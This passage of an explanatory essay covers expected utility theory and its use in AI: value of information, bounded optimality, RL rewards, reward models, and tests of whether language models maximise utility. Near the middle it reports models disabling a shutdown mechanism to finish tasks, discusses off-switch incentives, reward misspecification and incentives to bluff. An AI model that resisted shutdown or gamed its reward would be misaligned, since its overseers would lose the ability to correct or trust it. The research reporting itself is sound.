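| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 |

If *p* is the probability of illness, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{treat})=80p+90(1-p)=90-10p,\qquad EU(\text{do not treat})=100(1-p)=100-100p$$

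Treating is better when 90*p* is greater than 10, so the physician should treat if the chance of illness exceeds one ninth. The threshold is low because leaving an ill patient untreated lowers utility by 80 units, whereas treating a healthy one lowers it by only 10.

At a 10 per cent chance of illness, treatment has an expected utility of 89 and no treatment 90, so she should not treat. Suppose a free test can tell her for certain whether the patient is ill. She will then treat him only if he is ill, which gives an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 100 = 98. The value of information is the increase in expected utility from learning something before acting, here 98 − 90 = 8.

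An imperfect test is worth less. If it detects 90 per cent of illnesses but wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients, a positive result raises the chance of illness to 50 per cent and a negative one lowers it to about 1 per cent. She would treat only after a positive result, and her expected utility would be 96.3, so the test is worth 6.3. A test that could not raise the chance of illness above one ninth would be worth nothing, even if it gave her information about the disease, because it would not change her decision.

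If the perfect test lowers utility by 2 units, it is worth using only when the chance of illness is between 2.5 and 80 per cent. Below that range the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above it she should treat without testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* sets out this method for physicians.

### The rational agent and the number of cases

By the 1990s, the rule had become a definition of what AI researchers were trying to build. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines a rational agent as one that always chooses the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. When the measure is a utility function, this is expected utility maximisation. The definition does not require the agent to contain that function, so a program that looks up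 its actions in a table is rational if they are the right actions.

The definition does assume that the agent can find the right action in time. This is the rule's fourth assumption, and the physician example doesn't show how demanding it is. With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ possible cases, so ten variables give about a thousand and 30 give more than a billion. Repeated decisions add to the difficulty. If a physician can treat or wait each week, and the patient then either improves or does not, the number of possible histories quadruples each week. Ten weeks give about a million histories and 50 weeks about 10³⁰.

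Belief networks help, because a program can often work on one part of the network at a time. By 1991 one program could diagnose nerve and muscle disorders in under five seconds using a network of about 1,000 variables. But Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in belief networks is NP-hard, which means that any method that was fast for every network would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which none is known. Programs therefore often estimate probabilities by generating random cases and counting. They can stop at any time and give an answer, though halving the error takes about four times as many cases.

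### The value of further calculation

A program that can stop at any moment needs a way to decide when to stop. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. In a 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz worked out what this implies for computers. An emergency physician may do better with a rough answer now than with an exact one in ten minutes. He wrote that a shortage of time can therefore "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics".

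We can estimate the value of a calculation in the same way as the value of a test. Suppose a program puts the patient's chance of illness at 10 per cent, and expects that another minute of computing will change its estimate to either 2 or 18 per cent, with equal chances. At 2 per cent it would recommend no treatment, with an expected utility of 98, and at 18 per cent it would recommend treatment, with 88.2. The average is 93.1, compared with 90 for acting now, so the calculation is worth 3.1 units before costs. If a minute's delay costs the patient 2 units, the program should continue, and if it costs 5, it should stop. In general,

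$$\text{value of a calculation}=E\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid\text{result})\Big]-\max_a EU(a)-\text{cost}$$

where *a* ranges over the available acts and *E* is the average over the possible results.

*Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that decided how long to analyse the case of a patient with breathing trouble. It kept narrowing the range in which a crucial probability could lie, while estimating the value of narrowing it further. When that value fell to zero, the program recommended immediate action.

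The formula assumes that the program will act straight after the calculation, which can make the program stop calculating too soon. Suppose the chance of illness is 5 per cent. One step of computing will change it to either 10 per cent or zero, with equal chances. If it is 10 per cent, a second step will change it to either 20 per cent or zero, again with equal chances. The first step alone has no value, because neither result would lead to treatment. But the two steps together have a one-in-four chance of reaching 20 per cent, where treating is 8 units better than not treating, so they are worth 2 units before deducting anything for the computing itself. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald therefore defined the full value of a computation by assuming that the program continues in the best way afterwards. That value is usually too hard to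 calculate exactly.

Estimating the value of a calculation also takes time, so perhaps the program should first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how a program should divide its time between planning a computation and carrying it out, but working out the best division also takes time. In practice, designers stop after one level and use an estimate that takes little computation, which often works. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) cites programs that used one-step estimates and planned better than programs that used none, though it does not show that one level is the right place to stop.

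### Judging programs instead of single acts

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to avoid the regress by changing what we judge. A designer cannot choose a machine's acts one by one, only the program that produces them. Their standard, bounded optimality, is therefore to find the program that does best on a given machine. If *M* is the machine, **E** the range of situations it may face and *V* the expected utility of running a program there, the best program is

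$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ contains every program that the machine can run.

In chess, a program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. No program can play perfectly within the time limit. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament play, even if nobody knows which one.

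Russell and Subramanian illustrate the standard with three procedures that a machine could run before a deadline. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a machine with no answer by then scores nothing.

| Procedure | Running time | Expected utility of its answer | Chance of finishing | Expected utility of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
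| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but the medium one is the better program. The slow one would be best if the deadline were known to be eight seconds. Running several procedures in turn can also help. In a simulated mail sorter that had to read each letter before the next arrived, the best sequence of procedures did about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure on the same machine.

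Sometimes the designer does not even know how the deadline is distributed. She can then run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If the interruption comes after *t* seconds, one of these programs was designed for a deadline between *t* and 2*t*. Running it and all the earlier ones takes less than 4*t* seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes them within *t* seconds and has an answer as good as the best program for a deadline of *t* could give.

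Bounded optimality removes the regress for the machine, because a program's results already reflect the time it spends estimating the value of its own calculations. If the estimates are not worth making, a program without them scores higher. The designer must still find the best program, however, and deciding how long to search for it raises the same regress. The problem is easier for her than for the machine, since she can spend months on a program that will then make millions of decisions. But Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for simple programs, and conceded that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for more complex ones. The designer also needs a utility function and a probability for each situation the machine may face, so bounded optimality deals with the fourth assumption but still relies on the first two.

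The best program for a finite machine may also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since perfect consistency can take more computation than it is worth. Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in finding good programs, and developers now find many of their programs by training them to earn reward.

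## Reward as the utility of a trained agent

A chess program makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses. Each move affects which positions it can reach later, so how good a move is depends on the moves that follow it. In reinforcement learning, developers let a program act and give it a number, the reward, after each step or at the end of the task. Training then adjusts the program to increase its expected total reward.

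### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, such as the position on the board. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward for that transition. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so the agent's total, or return, is

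$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for an 80 per cent chance of a reward of 2 at the next step. Waiting has an expected reward of 1.6. If γ is 0.9, that is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 now, so the agent should wait. If γ is 0.5, it is worth only 0.8, so the agent should take the 1. The two options are equally good when γ is 0.625.

The discount factor resembles Bentham's weight for nearness, but it need not express impatience. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a chance of the task ending early has the same effect as discounting. If every step has a 10 per cent chance of ending the task, an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting should choose as if γ were 0.9.

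The value of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from it. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equation gives this value in terms of the values of the states that may come next:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* an action and *s*′ a possible next state. With γ at 0.9, the state in the example has a value of 1.44. An agent one step away from that state can value its own state at 0.9 × 1.44, or about 1.30, without working out again what it will do after the step.

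This saves a lot of calculation. The physician with 50 weekly decisions faced about 10³⁰ possible histories. But if ten states cover everything that matters for the patient's future, she needs only 500 values, which she can calculate backwards from the last week. Chess and language have far too many states for this, so developers train neural networks to estimate the values or to choose good actions directly.

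### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals fit this description.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. The ranking may be the designer's rather than the agent's. If it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and we could define the reward for each step as the resulting increase in utility. But that reward might depend on the whole history. For it to depend only on the latest transition, the ranking must also satisfy a fifth axiom.

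Let *t* be a transition, let *A* and *B* be two possible continuations, and let *tA* be *t* followed by *A*. The axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,tA+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,B\ \sim\ \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,tB+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,A$$

If γ is 1, an even chance of *tA* or *B* is as good as an even chance of *tB* or *A*, so it does not matter which of the two continuations *t* delays. If γ is lower, putting *t* first shrinks the difference between *A* and *B* by that factor. Writing the axiom in utilities and rearranging it gives

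$$u(tA)-\gamma u(A)=u(tB)-\gamma u(B)$$

The left side does not involve *B* and the right side does not involve *A*, so this quantity is the same for every continuation. If we call it *r*(*t*), then *u*(*tA*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*u*(*A*), which is the pattern in Bellman's equation. The discount factor γ may differ between transitions.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a condition that is easier to interpret. Preferences must be memoryless, meaning that what has already happened never changes the ranking of what may come next. With the four older axioms, this gives each transition a reward and a positive number that multiplies all later rewards. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so later rewards may count for more. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger condition, additivity, which makes every multiplier 1.

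Some simple goals fail these conditions. Suppose a security robot patrols a building twice, by the north or the south route, and its owner wants the second round to differ from the first. Which route is better for the second round then depends on the route taken in the first. A discount factor can shrink the difference in value between the two routes but cannot reverse it, so no reward for single rounds expresses this goal. The designer can solve the problem by including the first route in the state description, because the reward for the second round can then depend on both routes.

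Bowling and colleagues show that other goals, such as those that include a limit on an average, can violate the older axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its expected damage at 1 or less. Plan A brings 10 deliveries and damage of 1, while plan B brings 12 deliveries and damage of 2. B exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot in its garage half the time. A then brings 5 expected deliveries and expected damage of 0.5, while B brings 6 expected deliveries and expected damage of 1. B is now within the limit, so it is the better plan. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, because both plans were given the same chance of staying in the garage.

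Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single number also cannot express goals whose parts are incomparable, as happiness and justice may be. They would keep reward but want designers to know what they give up by using it. The alternatives have drawbacks too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying goals and concluded that none both expresses the widest range of goals and makes training easy.

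Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom and keep the others. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. The agent ranks plans lexically, by safety first and reward second, so it would choose a route that is 99.9 per cent safe and earns 1 over one that is 99.8 per cent safe and earns 1,000.

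This kind of goal is easier to work with than the delivery robot's. If there are finitely many states and the agent discounts the future, at least one policy is best from every starting state and never requires acting at random, whereas a goal with a limit on an average may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. The reward would also hardly ever matter, because it only breaks exact ties in safety, which would be as rare as ties in other lexical rankings.

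### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers estimate rewards from people's choices for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where nobody can write a formula for quality. In the usual method, which Benavoli and colleagues outline, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

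Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Under the logistic formula, if two answers have equal rewards, raters pick each one half the time. They pick the one with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 2. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

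The fitted reward is not a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. They measured the gap between two outcomes by the gambles a person would accept, whereas this method measures it by the share of raters who prefer one to the other. Suppose 99 per cent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 60 per cent prefer a medical answer that warns against a dangerous mixture of drugs to the same answer without the warning, because many raters overlook the danger. The spelling mistake changes the reward by ln 99, or 4.6, and the warning changes it by ln 1.5, or 0.4. Anyone who understood the danger would accept a spelling mistake to avoid even a small risk of poisoning, but the mistake affects the reward more than eleven times as much as the warning does.

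The scale would be right if raters compared true utilities and made random errors of the same typical size in every comparison. None of the axioms supports this assumption, and raters probably make larger errors about medicine than about spelling. An even split is also hard to interpret, because the fitted rewards are equal whether the raters found the answers equally good, could not compare them, or disagreed with one another.

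The reward model is least reliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for drifting away from how it behaved before this training. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability that the trained model does, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

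where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If β is 1, always giving the better answer scores 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, while giving it 73 per cent of the time scores 0.62, the highest score possible. If β is 0.1, the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

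An expected utility maximiser would always give the better answer. If two answers were equally good, it might mix them, but any other mixture would be just as good. Under the penalty, one mixture is best, because the penalty on an answer grows with the probability that the trained model gives it. No utility function that depends only on the answer can make one mixture better than all the others.

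### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need raters. They often set the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If *q* is the model's chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of *q*, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever *q* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has an expected reward of about 1/365.

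In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. They asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Developers also compare their models on tests that encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

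They propose deducting points for mistakes. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected reward for answering is then

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.2 under a penalty of 3, so it should answer. Under a penalty of 9 its expected reward is −1, so it should say "I don't know".

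A developer can also reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that states a confidence *p* receives 2*p* − *p*² if it is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. This is de Finetti's penalty for stated beliefs with a point added for a right answer, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 80 per cent, its expected reward is 0.64 if it states 0.8, but only 0.60 if it states 1.

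Training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user sets was harder than the formula suggests. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure largely to the training algorithm, which compared several attempts at each question and divided their rewards by the standard deviation. If half the attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know", rewards of −1 and 0 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of −9 and 0, so the model receives the same signal for a small penalty as for a large one.

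He and colleagues removed the division. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their model declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but at 0.9 it was still right less often than the user had asked.

They also had to change the size of the rewards. In theory, multiplying every reward for a given threshold by the same positive number changes no choice. But training was unstable with full-sized penalties, and when they scaled the rewards down from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds. Scaling the rewards down gradually gave the best balance.

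A model still has an incentive to bluff when human raters judge its answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

### Why the best estimate is usually too high

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, even if the agent's estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the highest error, so if it trusts its estimates, it expects 0.85 on average from an option worth 0.

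The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the average disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the value it expected beforehand, and moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose it expects options to be worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 should shrink to 3 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.3. An estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 should shrink to 1 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the second option is better. If the agent's prior expectations are accurate, the options it chooses will be worth as much, on average, as its adjusted estimates. The curse therefore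 comes from choosing by raw estimates, whereas expected utility maximisation uses what the agent believes after taking their reliability into account.

More options make the problem worse. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). If all the answers are equally good and the errors are like those above, the highest reward overstates the answer's quality by an average of 1.03 standard deviations with four answers and 1.77 with 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this overestimate keeps growing with N, roughly as √(2 ln N) when N is large.

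Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal for it. Training also depends on the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a language model less well than one that makes mistakes. For instance, if the model with the perfect ranking gives nearly the same reward to every answer, the language model has little to learn from.

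Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. After the first rewrite, between 4 and 39 per cent of new versions, depending on the model and the task, were real improvements. When the test had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on questions that had not been used to select it. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting new versions did not improve the final results. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions estimated the improvement correctly on average, though single estimates were off by about six points.

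### What the reward leaves out

A reward can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. Suppose a taxi can hurry by any amount *s* from 0 to 10. Its passengers gain 10*s* from arriving sooner and lose *s*² from the added danger, so their utility is 10*s* − *s*², which reaches its maximum of 25 at *s* = 5. If the reward counts only the time saved, the taxi will choose *s* = 10. Its passengers then have a utility of 0, the same as if it had not hurried.

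As training raises *s* from 0 to 5, the passengers are better off and the reward looks well chosen. Beyond 5, further gains in reward come at their expense. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar case exactly, for a model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. Choosing whichever of several outputs scores highest on a flawed reward first raises the true reward to about 0.68. As the number of outputs to choose from grows, the true reward falls towards 0.10, because the output with the highest flawed score is a poor one and is chosen more often. With a different flawed reward, the true reward falls from the start.

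A penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the taxi near *s* = 5, but only if the designer sets the penalty to the right strength. The designer cannot find that strength from the flawed reward alone, because that reward keeps rising as *s* passes 5.

An agent with a fixed goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned partway through a series of tasks that they would be shut down. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Russell's argument predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour is not enough to show that the models were maximising anything.

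### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the main evidence about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed what this implies for a machine with an off switch.

Suppose a robot can book a holiday for its owner and assigns equal probability to the trip being worth 10 or −6 to her. Booking at once has an expected utility of 2, and doing nothing has 0. The robot can also propose the trip and let her switch the robot off if she objects. If she allows the trip only when it is worth 10, proposing it has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Leaving her the switch has the highest expected utility because her decision provides information about what the trip is worth to her.

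The advantage of deferring depends on how reliable she is and how uncertain the robot is. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring has an expected utility of 5 − 8*e*, which is better than booking at once only if *e* is below 37.5 per cent. If the robot is instead 90 per cent sure that the trip is worth 10, booking at once has an expected utility of 8.4, and the robot should defer only if her error rate is below about 6 per cent. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring. As the robot learns what she wants, it has less reason to leave her in control, which is safe only if what it has learned is right.

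Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind always leaves a fully rational person in control. When she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves her in control only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utilities. A standard reward model does not track this uncertainty, because it gives each answer a single number. If she must choose between options she cannot compare, her inconsistent choices also give the robot a reason to overrule her.

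To infer its owner's preferences from her behaviour, the robot must also separate them from her beliefs, as Ramsey had to in 1926. This requires a theory of how her beliefs and mistakes affect her choices. If that theory is wrong, observing more choices may only make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The robot can also be uncertain only about possibilities its designers included. Suppose they let a taxi consider every trade-off between speed and fuel but leave out danger. After years of observing its passengers, the taxi can become nearly certain which trade-off best fits their behaviour. It will then have little incentive to let them stop it, even when they want to stop it because they feel in danger.

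## Tests of whether language models maximise expected utility

Developers train language models to earn reward, but the trained model need not maximise anything itself. To find out whether it does, researchers have given models the kinds of choices that Mosteller and Nogee gave their students and guardsmen. The results can seem to conflict, partly because they answer four different questions: whether a model's stated preferences among outcomes fit a single ranking, whether its choices among gambles fit a probability-weighted average of utilities, whether its probabilities are accurate, and whether it acts on the preferences it states. A model could pass the first two tests and fail the others. In these studies, a model "prefers" an outcome if it usually picks that outcome when asked, whether or not it wants anything.

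### One ranking of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported the best-known test of whether a model has a single ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

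They then gave each outcome *x* a utility that varies randomly around an average *m*(*x*), with variance *v*(*x*). If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of picking *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m(x)-m(y)}{\sqrt{v(x)+v(y)}}\right)$$

If both variances are ½, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time when the averages differ by 1, and 98 per cent of the time when they differ by 2.

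The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes that Mazeika's team sampled formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

More recent models also have consistent rankings. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models released between late 2025 and the first half of 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Some outcomes were policies, and others involved saving people of various religions or nationalities, or animals of various species. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used these to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of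 the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

However, a consistent ranking is weak evidence of a goal. A program that always picked the description that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict its choices perfectly.

Forced choice also hides incomparability. Suppose a model cannot compare the priesthood with either of two army posts, but always picks the better-paid army post over the other. If it has to answer "A" or "B", it might pick the priesthood half the time against each post. The formula can reproduce this pattern by giving the priesthood a very large variance. The fit would look good, but the model's inability to compare the options would appear as noise in the priesthood's utility.

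Asking in both orders can hide a different problem. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) tested for this by offering twelve models two identical investment portfolios. On a scale where 1 means a model treats both positions equally, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. This position bias makes no difference to an investor when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice between two portfolios of nearly equal value.

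Wording also affects what models choose. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and a cheaper one. On average, they picked the premium product more than twice as often when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, but a treat may be a different outcome from a routine purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account changes the outcome less, but still made models 36 per cent more likely to choose the premium product.

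### Choices among gambles

Mazeika's team included lotteries among the options to test how models combine utilities with probabilities, which a ranking of sure outcomes cannot show. For example, if a model maximises expected utility and its fitted utilities for $100 and for nothing are 2 and −1, a fair coin toss between them should have a fitted utility of ½. The typical gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The gap also shrank for events without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028, whose utility should equal the expected utility across the possible Democratic winners.

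This agreement is not guaranteed, because the fitted scale, like a reward model's, measures the gap between two options by how consistently one is picked over the other. But the error shrinking as models get larger shows only that larger models come closer to the expected utility rule, not that they follow it.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms separately. They used small models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.1 from July 2024, two versions of Qwen3 from April 2025 and Olmo 3 from late 2025.

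| Axiom | Example of the test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | the answer changes with the order, or the model declines to compare |
| Transitivity | each pair from three options: a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs one, and a silence that costs one | the three answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble on $30 or $10 as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent | the model switches more than once |
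| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67 per cent chance of each with $10 otherwise | the preference reverses |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that calculates expected payoffs correctly will pass both tests, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction. Allais gave Savage no such instruction. Because these tests include one, they could easily miss a model that shares Allais's preferences.

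Some answers were hardly choices. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the larger Qwen3 model generated a long argument that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30.

In their later gambles, Tak and colleagues did not tell the models what goal to pursue. With reasoning switched on, the smaller Qwen3 model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. Models without reasoning often barely responded to expected value. When the researchers told the Qwen3 model to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, so a sentence in the prompt could completely change its apparent utility curve.

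Most of the models also strongly preferred drawing from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to drawing from one with an unknown mixture. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, but in their example only a red ball wins. A model that thought red slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn would make the same choice while maximising expected utility. To rule this out, the experimenter must also offer a bet on black, as Ellsberg did.

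Buchanan and Foster measured attitudes to risk from the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. They offered portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and the model had to answer immediately with one letter. The twelve models ranged from Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, to Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, from 2026. If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points, the fitted utility of a portfolio is

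$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

This is the expected utility of an investor whose utility for a return *x* is *x* − β*x*². The risk aversion β was positive for every model, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has 12 and 30. With a β of 0.003, their expected utilities are 7.5 and 8.9, so the investor prefers the riskier one. With a β of 0.011, they are 6.2 and 0.5.

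The formula can only be an approximation, because at a β of 0.011 it implies that a return above 45 per cent is worse than one of 45 per cent. It was quite a good fit for the models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read, but a much worse fit for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preference cycles were rare, though Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, at 0.857 out of 1.

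All twelve models did worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to one of the original two. Adding it often changed the relative odds of a model choosing each of the original two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition has a similar name to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but is stricter. The odds can shift without changing which portfolio the model favours, so the shift matters mainly when two options are nearly equal.

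Training can also change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 model towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on new portfolios. The other models' figures therefore probably reflect how their developers trained them, and could change with further training.

The quadratic formula would have missed some ways of breaking the rule. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, May 2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from June 2024, over gambles on $0, $50 and $100. In each of 3,000 rounds, the model chose between two gambles, and its choice was then paired with a new random gamble for the next round. Gambles it liked stayed in play longer, so counting the chosen gambles gave a map of its preferences.

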